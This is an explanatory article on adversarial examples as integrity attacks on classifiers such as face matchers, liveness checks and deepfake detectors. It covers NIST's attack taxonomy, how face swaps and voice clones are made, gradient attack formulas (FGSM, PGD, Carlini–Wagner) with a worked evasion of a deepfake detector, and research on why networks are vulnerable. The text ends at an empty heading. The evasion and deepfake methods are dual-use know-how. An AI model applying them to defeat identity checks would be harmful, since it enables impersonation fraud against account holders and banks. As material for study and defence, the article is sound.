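# Adversarial examples as integrity attacks on machine-learning models, and their part in deepfake fraud

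## What integrity attacks are and how they are classified

An integrity attack makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer that serves the attacker. For example, a bank's face check may accept a stranger as the account holder, or a deepfake detector may pass a forged video as authentic. The attack changes the model's answers without shutting the model down or exposing confidential information. The attacker may change the input, corrupt the training data, or alter the answer before it reaches whoever acts on it.

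Adversarial examples are the best-studied means of attacking a model's integrity. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a photograph with a faint computed pattern laid over it can fool a model while looking unchanged to a person. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals impersonate people with synthetic faces and voices, developed separately. Some of it has to get past a model, such as the face check for opening an account on a phone, while the rest only has to convince a person. Adversarial examples can play a part in a fraud only if it has to get past a model, so it helps to classify the attacks before asking how common they are.

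### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

The models in question are mostly classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input (an image, a recording, an email) and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers do not write the function by hand. They collect examples with known labels, and a training algorithm searches a large family of candidate functions for the one that makes the least costly mistakes on those examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, an early paper on attacks of this kind, write the search as

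f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ its correct label, F the family of candidates, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. The sum runs over the training examples and nothing else. For f* to do well on new inputs, the new inputs have to come from the same distribution as the old ones, an assumption that statisticians call stationarity. An attacker is somebody with a reason to break it.

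Most classifiers first compute a score, then compare it with a threshold T, giving one answer if the score is at or above T and the other if it is below. A face matcher, for example, takes two images, such as a selfie and the portrait on an identity card, and decides whether they show the same person. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. The system then scales both embeddings to length 1 and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is the usual scoring method according to the online text *Face Verification, Liveness, and Presentation-Attack Detection*. Two embeddings that point the same way score close to 1, and unrelated ones score much lower.

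A matcher can err by accepting an impostor (a false acceptance) or by rejecting the right person (a false rejection). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face matchers, measures these errors as rates at a fixed threshold, T. The false match rate is how often images of two different people score at or above T. The false non-match rate is how often two images of the same person score below it.

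Moving the threshold T reduces one error but increases the other. In an invented example, a matcher compares 1,000 genuine pairs of images, which each show one person, and 1,000 impostor pairs, which each show two. With T at 0.4, it might reject 5 genuine pairs and accept 20 impostor pairs. With T at 0.6, it might accept only 1 impostor pair but reject 40 genuine ones. Only a better encoder reduces both errors. Operators therefore tend to choose the false match rate they can accept, set T to achieve it, and report the resulting false non-match rate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press account of NIST results from March 2026, gives typical figures. With the false match rate fixed at 0.000001, an algorithm just above the middle of a field of more than 350 had a false non-match rate of 0.0108. At that setting, it accepts one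 impostor pair in a million and rejects about one genuine pair in 93. Rules for digital identity are looser. In 2023 NIST proposed tightening its required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

A rate of one in a million is a strong guarantee against chance matches. NIST estimates it by comparing many images of different people, preferably of similar age, sex and ethnicity, none of whom is trying to pass for another. The rate puts no limit on someone who can choose the input, because that person needs only one image that scores above T and can search for it.

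Matching is only part of a face check, since a printed photograph of the account holder would match very well. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric log-in components under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which cover both matching and presentation attack detection, the automated process of telling genuine subjects from people who show the sensor a fake. Liveness checks do much the same job by testing whether a face or voice comes from a live person present at the time. Where machine learning does this job, the check contains a second classifier with its own score and threshold, and an impostor has to get past both classifiers.

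### How people make deepfakes

A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with machine learning to show a person doing or saying something they did not. The classic face-swap method uses an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses a picture of a face into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. The maker trains one shared encoder on footage of two people, A and B, with a separate decoder for each. Because both people share the encoder, the code comes to represent what varies in the same way for both, such as pose, expression and lighting, while each decoder supplies its own person's features. The maker then passes a frame of A through the encoder and B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression, and software blends that face back into the frame. Many newer tools need no training for each new victim. They compute an identity embedding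 from a single photograph, often with the same kind of encoder that a face matcher uses, and a generator applies that identity to the face in front of the camera. Some tools do this fast enough for a live call.

Voice cloning divides the work in a similar way. An encoder reduces a sample of someone's speech, sometimes only a few seconds long, to an embedding of how that person sounds. A synthesis model uses the embedding to predict how that voice would sound reading a given text. Its output is typically a spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time) or a sequence of audio codes, which a final network turns into a playable waveform. Voice conversion, a variant, starts from the fraudster's live speech instead of text and changes the voice while keeping the words and timing.

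Neither deepfake method involves a target model. A deepfake's maker aims to produce a good likeness, which fools people and machines for the same reason. Adversarial examples are meant to make a particular classifier err, and attackers usually compute them by working backwards from the scores of that classifier or a stand-in.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long classified attacks by the property they break, and *Security and Privacy*, a teaching text on machine learning in software, applies the same classification to models. Confidentiality attacks obtain private information, integrity attacks manipulate data or decisions, and availability attacks take the system down. Against a bank's face check, a confidentiality attack could extract customers' portraits from the model, an integrity attack could get a stranger accepted, and an availability attack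 could stop everyone from logging in.

The standard definitions for machine learning now come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy that NIST published as AI 100-2. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to perform badly at its intended purpose and to produce predictions that serve the adversary's purpose. It uses "privacy", the field's usual term, for what older schemes call confidentiality, and the category covers theft of the model as well as exposure of its training data.

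These categories can overlap. Barreno and colleagues distinguish availability attacks from integrity attacks partly by the number of errors they cause. An availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. Someone who tampers with a face dataset could carry out either kind of attack, depending on how much of the data they corrupt and how carefully. A breach of confidentiality can also prepare for an attack on integrity. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of an open guide by security practitioners, notes that attackers may steal a live model so they can experiment on the copy, without rate limits or monitoring, until they find an input that fools it.

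### The classification of 2006

Barreno and colleagues, five computer scientists at Berkeley, classified attacks along three axes. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that monitors network traffic and labels each event as normal or an intrusion.

The influence axis separates causative attacks, which change what the model learns by altering its training data, from exploratory attacks, which look for mistakes the trained model already makes. Specificity is a continuous range from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any mistake. The security violation axis separates integrity attacks from availability attacks. In a face check, a causative, targeted integrity attack would corrupt the training data so that the matcher accepts one particular impostor. An exploratory, indiscriminate integrity attack would try faces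 on the trained matcher until one gave access to any account.

Most of this classification is still in use under other names. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a later paper that adopts the same division, already uses the word poisoning for the manipulation of training data. Exploratory attacks on integrity correspond roughly to what researchers now call evasion, which means attacking a trained model through its input. The match is inexact because the exploratory category also included probing a model merely to learn about it, and NIST would classify some of that probing as a privacy attack.

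The meaning of integrity has widened since 2006. In the scheme Barreno and colleagues proposed that year, an integrity attack produces false negatives, which are intrusions that the system labels normal. The equivalent error in a face matcher is a false match. Statisticians would count it as a false positive, since "match" is the positive answer, but in both cases the system lets in something hostile. The NIST definition covers any wrong prediction that suits the adversary. Suppose a politician's opponents want a deepfake detector, a classifier that labels media as authentic or synthetic, to reject a genuine recording of a speech. This single false alarm has no natural place in the 2006 scheme, but it is an ordinary integrity violation under NIST's definition.

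Barreno and colleagues also used "attack" for acts against the learning system and "intrusion" for acts against the computers it protects. This distinction suits fraud well. Taking money from an account is an intrusion, while fooling the model that protects the account is an attack, which may or may not be a step towards taking the money.

### The NIST classification

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge.

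The types of system are predictive AI, which assigns classes or estimates quantities, and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. An attack is classified by the system it targets. Face matchers, liveness checks and deepfake detectors are predictive. A face-swapping tool is generative, but a fraudster who uses it as its makers intended is not attacking it. The stages are training and deployment. The goals for predictive systems are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Generative systems have the same three plus misuse, which means getting around the developer's built-in restrictions.

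Capability means what the attacker can touch, and Vassilev and colleagues count six forms of it:

- control of part of the training data;
- control of the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set;
- control of the inputs at deployment, which they call testing data;
- control of the source code, including third-party libraries;
- query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers;
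- "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but cannot decide how they are labelled.

Attacks are also classified by what the attacker knows about the model. This is separate from what the attacker can do, since a person may know every parameter of a model without being able to change any. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, from the training data to the architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and uses the same interface as any other user. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box assumption is very strong. Its main use is to test a system against the worst possible adversary, and they regard black-box attacks as the most practical.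 A criminal trying to get past a bank's face check will normally start with only black-box access, so a white-box result from a laboratory is weak evidence of what that criminal can do.

For predictive AI the index of integrity violations has seven entries:

- Evasion: the attacker changes an input so that the finished model misclassifies it.
- Black-box evasion: the attacker does the same with query access alone.
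- Targeted poisoning: the attacker plants training examples that make the model err on a few chosen inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning: the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples, and later to an input, so that the model errs when the pattern is present.
- Clean-label poisoning: the attacker plants training examples without any control over their labels.
- Clean-label backdoor: the attacker installs a backdoor under the same restriction.
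- Model poisoning: the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, for example as a supplier of the model or as one of several parties who train it jointly.

The categories in this working list overlap. Black-box evasion is evasion by an attacker who knows less about the model, and clean-label poisoning is also listed under availability attacks. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to influence both the training data and the later input. The scheme applies to any type of data, so attacks on voice checks fall under the same headings as attacks on face checks.

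Evasion is the type of attack that matters most for deepfakes. It includes more than the textbook case, in which the change is so small that people still see the original class while the model assigns another. The first real-world case that Vassilev and colleagues give is ID.me, a company whose face check several US state workforce agencies used to verify people claiming benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, some with deepfakes, and some with images or video of somebody else. That figure counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and does not separate the deepfakes from the masks. The same passage describes a man who used wigs, which are not small perturbations, to get fake driver's licences verified as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

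Evasion is the wider term, and an adversarial example is one way to do it. In an adversarial example, the model's answer differs from a person's. A person still sees the same face or scam web page, but the model no longer classifies it correctly. The alteration need not come from an optimization procedure. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used cropping, masking and blurring. A convincing deepfake usually creates no such difference between model and person, because it changes whom the picture shows for any viewer.

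### Tampering with the output

All seven entries describe cases where the model itself goes wrong. An attacker can also let the model answer correctly and change the answer before another system acts on it. OWASP (2023), a volunteer community whose lists of common software weaknesses are standard reading for developers, included this in its top ten security issues for machine learning as the "output integrity attack". Output tampering is a plainer name. In OWASP's example, someone gains access to the output of a hospital's diagnostic model and changes the diagnoses, so that patients receive the wrong treatment. In a face check, an attacker could change a verification company's result from "no match" to "match" before it reaches the bank's server.

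The likely attackers are therefore different. OWASP names outside attackers, insiders, and third parties who handle the model's inputs and outputs. They need access to the path between the model and the decision, but no knowledge of neural networks. The countermeasures come from ordinary computer security and include digital signatures on results, encrypted connections, and logs that reveal tampering.

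That is probably why NIST's list has no such entry. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. The OWASP AI Exchange's guide also classes interference with a live model's input or output logic as a conventional threat, and suggests protecting against a "man in the middle" who intercepts traffic. These are reasons to leave the entry out, and OWASP still labels its own top ten a draft. But a fraud victim loses the same money whether the attack targets the model or the platform around it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* says that "the model is not the system", and even a matcher that resists every perturbation can't prevent fraud if an attacker can alter its verdicts in transit.

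### Six cases

To illustrate the categories, the table lists six ways someone might try to defeat an identity check or steal money by impersonation.

| Case | Which model errs | Stage | Class of attack | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo with computed noise, submitted to a face matcher | The matcher | Deployment | Evasion | Yes |
| A face dataset with planted pictures | The matcher that learns from it | Training | Poisoning | No |
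| A deepfake on a screen, held up to the camera | The liveness check | Deployment | Evasion, by presentation | Only with an added perturbation |
| A deepfake fed into the data stream behind the camera | The liveness check | Deployment | Evasion, by injection | Only with an added perturbation |
| A verdict changed in transit | None | After the model has answered | Output tampering | No |
| A cloned voice on the phone to an employee | None | None | Fraud against a person | No |

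The noisy photo is a textbook adversarial example, and its remaining classification depends on whether its maker had access to the model's internals (white box) or not (black box). Classifying the attack on the dataset also requires knowing the effect of the planted pictures. The attack is targeted poisoning if they make the matcher err on one chosen face, and a backdoor if they teach it to accept anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses. The harm may occur long after the poisoning, when someone wears the glasses.

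Suppose that a fraudster trying to pass a face check has convincingly swapped the account holder's face onto their own. The matcher gives the result a high score against the portrait on file, which in a narrow sense is correct, because both images show the same face. The liveness check fails by classifying a synthetic face as live. The face check as a whole has therefore done the opposite of its job, in the attacker's favour, which is all that NIST's definition requires. If the fraudster feeds the video in behind the camera, the video bypasses the sensor, and a liveness check that looks for traces of a screen or mask may find none. This kind of injection also involves conventional tampering with the phone or the software. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Revision 4 of NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines has added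 requirements for detecting injection.

NIST's classification does not cover the phone call in which an employee hears what sounds like the chief executive, believes it and makes a payment. No machine-learning system judges the call, so there is no system type, stage, model access or knowledge of a model to classify. The fraudster uses machine learning as a tool, much as a forger uses a printer. In the terms of Barreno and colleagues, this is an intrusion without an attack, and making a classifier more robust would not stop it.

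The same cloned voice becomes an attempt at evasion if a classifier screens the call, as when the company runs a deepfake detector on incoming calls or the bank checks the caller's voice against a stored recording. The clone may be good enough to succeed unaltered. If it fails, the fraudster has a reason to alter the audio in ways that make no difference to a listener but push the classifier's score across its threshold. The altered clone would be both a deepfake and an adversarial example.

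## How a small change to an input flips a classifier

To push a classifier's score across its threshold without changing what people see or hear, an attacker has to know which small changes move the score most. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can calculate these changes using the same mathematics used to train it.

Researchers first studied this weakness in spam filters and malware detectors, according to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In 2013 Biggio and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, and Szegedy and colleagues reported that image-classification networks had the same weakness. Some of the altered photographs looked identical to the originals, and networks with different designs or training data often misclassified the same ones, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial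 Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts.

### The attacker's problem

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Here x is that list, scaled so that each value lies between 0 and 1, y is the correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. This loss is 0.05 when the probability is 95%, and 1.90 when it is 15%.

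Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where δ is the list of changes and ε the perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, a common choice in research on small images, the attacker may move every value in the image, but none by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

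The budget can also limit the number of altered pixels or the straight-line distance between the two images. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but caution that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. In a "targeted" attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and so minimises the loss for that class instead of maximising it for the correct one. For a detector with two classes, authentic and fake, the two methods are equivalent.

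### Following the gradient

Brightening a single pixel value by a tiny amount can raise or lower the loss. The change in loss divided by the change in brightness is the slope for that value, and the gradient, written ∇ₓL, is the list of all 150,528 slopes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes for the parameters during training, can also compute all the input slopes in one pass. This requires the model's parameters, so attacks that compute the gradient this way are white-box attacks. An attacker without the parameters has to estimate the slopes or use those of another model.

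Goodfellow and colleagues turned the gradient into the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for each pixel value.
3. Discard the size of each slope and keep its sign.
4. Raise each value with a positive slope by ε, and lower each value with a negative slope by ε.

In symbols, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)). The formula uses only the sign of each slope, not its size, because the limit ε applies to each pixel value separately. Moving one value less doesn't allow another to move more, so a value with a slope of 0.001 should move as far as one with a slope of 0.3.

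On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this single step made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The budget was 0.25, which is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. A budget of only 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, a network for photographs, classified a picture.

The method is limited because slopes hold only near the point where they are measured. On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. A sixteenfold larger budget helped the attacker very little, probably because the large step followed slopes that no longer applied.

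Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and measures the slopes again after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))]

Here α is the step size, smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. If a pixel value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it may range from 92 to 108. When a step would take it from 107 to 109, the projection returns it to 108. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the loss with its sign reversed.)

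An attack that only increases the loss at each step could get stuck at a local maximum when a higher one is nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and projected gradient descent became a standard test of robustness. Surviving the test is evidence of robustness, not proof, because an isolated higher maximum may exist that no run has found.

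Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that works, where the other two methods look for the worst change within a fixed budget. Let Z be the model's raw scores, one per class, before it converts them into probabilities, and let t be the class the attacker wants. In its straight-line-distance version the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ₜ, −κ)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second measures how far the target class's score falls below the highest score among the other classes. Once the target class's score is higher than the others by a margin κ, the second term stops falling, and the optimiser can reduce the total only by shrinking δ. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker tries several values to find the smallest successful change. Setting κ to zero gives an example just over the decision boundary, and raising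 it makes the model misclassify the example with more confidence.

The attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The adversarial examples still existed, and the defence had only stopped the older methods from finding them. On one ImageNet network, the two researchers could cause errors by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value.

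All three methods compute a new δ for each input. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described the universal perturbation, a single δ that fools a model on many inputs, so the attacker can compute it once and reuse it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical linear deepfake detector multiplies each of an image's 150,528 pixel values by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score s. The probability that the image is fake is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. One deepfake scores +3, which means a 95% probability of being fake.

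The attacker has a budget of 8/255 and wants a lower score, so every value with a positive weight goes down by 8/255 and every value with a negative weight goes up by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by about 0.00003. Because they all push the same way, the total is

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72

The score falls from +3 to −1.72, and the probability falls from 95% to 15%. A budget of just over 5/255 would have been enough to bring the score below zero.

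Now suppose that somebody moves each value up or down by 8/255 at the toss of a coin. Most of the pushes cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n instead of n, so the score typically moves by

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

Both images contain equally strong noise, but the computed noise moves the score 388 times as far. Random noise would have to move the score about 250 times further than it typically does to bring it down to zero. A detector can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail on a computed pattern no stronger than the grain.

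The calculation leaves out the limits on pixel values. A pixel that is already black cannot get darker, so a real attack would achieve less than the full 4.72.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that if n inputs have weights of average size m, the score can move by εmn. This grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on the change to each input, ε, stays the same. If the image were 32 × 32 pixels and the weights were the same, the detector's score would move by less than 0.1. The comparison probably overstates the effect of size, because a detector with more inputs would tend to learn smaller weights. However, the advantage of aligned noise over random noise does not depend on the size of the weights, and is a factor of √n when they are all equal.

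In a linear model like this one, the best δ depends only on the weights, so the same pattern is a universal perturbation that lowers the score of every image by the same amount.

Real linear models behave much like the invented one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of adversarial images made with ε = 0.25.

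### Near-linearity

Researchers still disagree about why deep networks, which are not linear, are also vulnerable. An early idea was that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets scattered through the space of possible images, much as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes how this idea lost support when researchers found that adversarial examples form dense regions instead.

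Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train, so the arithmetic of the worked example applies approximately. In their main test, the researchers gradually moved an image along the fast-gradient direction and recorded the score for each class. The scores changed in conspicuously straight segments, and the network kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range of ε.

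They also checked whether other models repeated a deep network's mistakes. When a linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified an altered digit, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose confidence fades with distance from learned centres, matched the deep network's wrong answer in 54.3% of the cases where both erred. Much, but not all, of the deep network's behaviour under attack therefore resembles that of a linear model.

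*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more strictly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their output is a surface of flat pieces joined at creases, and the paper's method locates every crease on the line between two inputs. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, whereas they would lie on the same one if the linear explanation were exactly right. The paper also found significantly more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in a random direction.

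The paper presents this as a refutation of the claim, but it refutes only the strict version. A one-step attack only needs a surface that climbs steadily, and a surface with many creases can still do that. The creases do help to explain why many small steps work better than one large step, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also cites as evidence against the linear account.

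### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, but not what the model is responding to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that it responds to faint patterns in images that people do not use but that help to predict the correct label, so a network trained only for accuracy will learn them.

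In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even after an attacker chooses the worst δ within the budget for each image. Useful features that fail the second condition are "non-robust". They help classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make them indicate the wrong class.

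In the main test, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a small perturbation to each training picture so that a standard network would put it in another chosen class, then labeled the picture with that class. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog so that the network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". To a person, the results look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

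With new classes chosen at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy. With classes changed by a fixed rule, which turned every dog into a cat, for example, it reached 43.7%. Guessing would give about 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The fixed rule is the more demanding test because a network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would answer "cat" for every dog in the test and be wrong each time. The actual network's correct answers must have come from something else.

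Critics questioned how much of this accuracy came from non-robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy with random labels. These traces are a weaker explanation for the result with fixed-rule labels, because the robust features in that case mostly point to the wrong class.

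Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a broader objection. He trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. He treats the result of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from a model's errors. If he is right, their experiment still shows that a trained network's errors carry usable information, but it is weaker evidence about where in the image that information lies.

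Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features, and that a network trained on such examples does not become a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) formally distinguishes adversarial samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

The same paper revisits a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who built a training set of mostly robust features and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. At the common perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, ordinary training on such a set gave only 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for training on adversarial examples. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore helps much less at this limit than the original result might suggest.

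If the account is even partly right, deepfake detectors should be more vulnerable to adversarial examples than most classifiers. They are built to detect traces of synthesis that people miss, and some of those traces are likely to be faint patterns that a small computed change can erase or imitate.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some researchers argue that adversarial examples would exist whatever the network had learned, because of an effect in high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Suppose that inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 150,528 dimensions, and that a classifier errs on 1% of them. A typical input lies about 388 units from the centre, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 units of an error, whatever shape the region of errors has. For half of the inputs, a change of about 0.6% of the typical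 distance from the centre is therefore enough to cause an error.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the argument to image networks with random weights. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends it to targeted attacks and reports experimental evidence that the number of input dimensions drives the effect.

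Real photographs, however, are not spread through the space of possible images as a normal distribution would be. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of one class vary in only about 20 effective dimensions. They therefore attribute adversarial examples to the region of inputs that the network assigns to a class with high confidence, and they measured the size of that region.

They began with an image of pure random noise and followed the gradient until the network was, for example, more than 90% confident that it showed a cat. Repeating this gave a sample of images, and from the sample they computed an effective dimension,

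d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances along the sample's principal directions. The result is 1 if the images vary in a single direction, and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, the region filled more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions. Most of the images in such a region look like noise to people. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave a string of gibberish a region as large as the one it gave "a photo of a bedroom".

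A class region that fills nearly the whole space of possible images is close to every image, including photographs of other things. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have smaller regions that lie further from a random starting image, and they found both patterns across 18 networks. Even the most robust network had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of the same kind.

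This evidence is correlational, and the measured dimension partly reflects the vulnerability it is meant to explain. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies in nearly all dimensions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the sample is still almost pure noise and will seem to have a very high dimension.

### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether the training sets are too small. They studied an artificial problem with two classes in d dimensions, centred on θ* and −θ*. Each coordinate of a centre has a size of about 1, and each coordinate of an example has random noise of size up to about d^(1/4), which is much larger when d is large. Even with this much noise, one labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier that errs at most 1% of the time on ordinary inputs.

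A rough calculation shows why the same classifier fails under attack. Its weights are a copy of the one example, so they consist mainly of noise. On ordinary inputs this noise cancels out, as the coin tosses did in the worked example, and leaves a useful signal of about d. An attacker can align every change with the noise and move the score by about ε · d · d^(1/4), which exceeds d unless ε is tiny. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so n must be at least about ε²√d for the signal to exceed the attacker's effect on the score.

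Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible, because no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor. They also trained a network on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. Under attack, its accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images, as one would expect from a shortage of data.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) that the extra examples need not have labels. They split the error under attack into two parts, one for whether the answer is right and one for whether it stays the same when the input changes slightly. Only the first part needs labels. Later practice fits this account fairly well. Salvatore and colleagues note that leading robust networks train on extra images made by generative models, and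 the most robust network in their illustrations keeps 71% accuracy under attack.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two simple models that more training data can widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers' error on unaltered inputs before eventually narrowing it. The result concerns how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust, so it does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues.

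### Features that share neurons

The most recent explanation is that networks often represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A network represents each concept, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. When there are more concepts than neurons, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one concept slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few concepts are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated concepts, each of which adds to the activation of the concept that determines the classifier's output.

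If concept i has direction vᵢ and activity aᵢ, the network's reading for concept j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other concept i

The sum is the interference, and it would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that vulnerability rises with superposition in very small networks, but was tentative about how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. They built networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 neurons, and varied how many features were active at once in the data. Changes that increased superposition also made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip at one arrangement of features. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

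The researchers could not control superposition in ResNet18, a real image network, and could measure it only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features. These worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, as expected if those versions had less superposition. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. The one-step attack raised it only to 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

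Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made the account more precise in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They derived the best perturbation for a small linear network from the overlaps between directions, then compared it with what projected gradient descent found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, while random perturbations scored 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

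When Stevinson and colleagues compressed an image classifier's ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their image results cover only the network's final layer, so interference in earlier layers could matter more than the 0.16 suggests.

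### Where the predictions conflict
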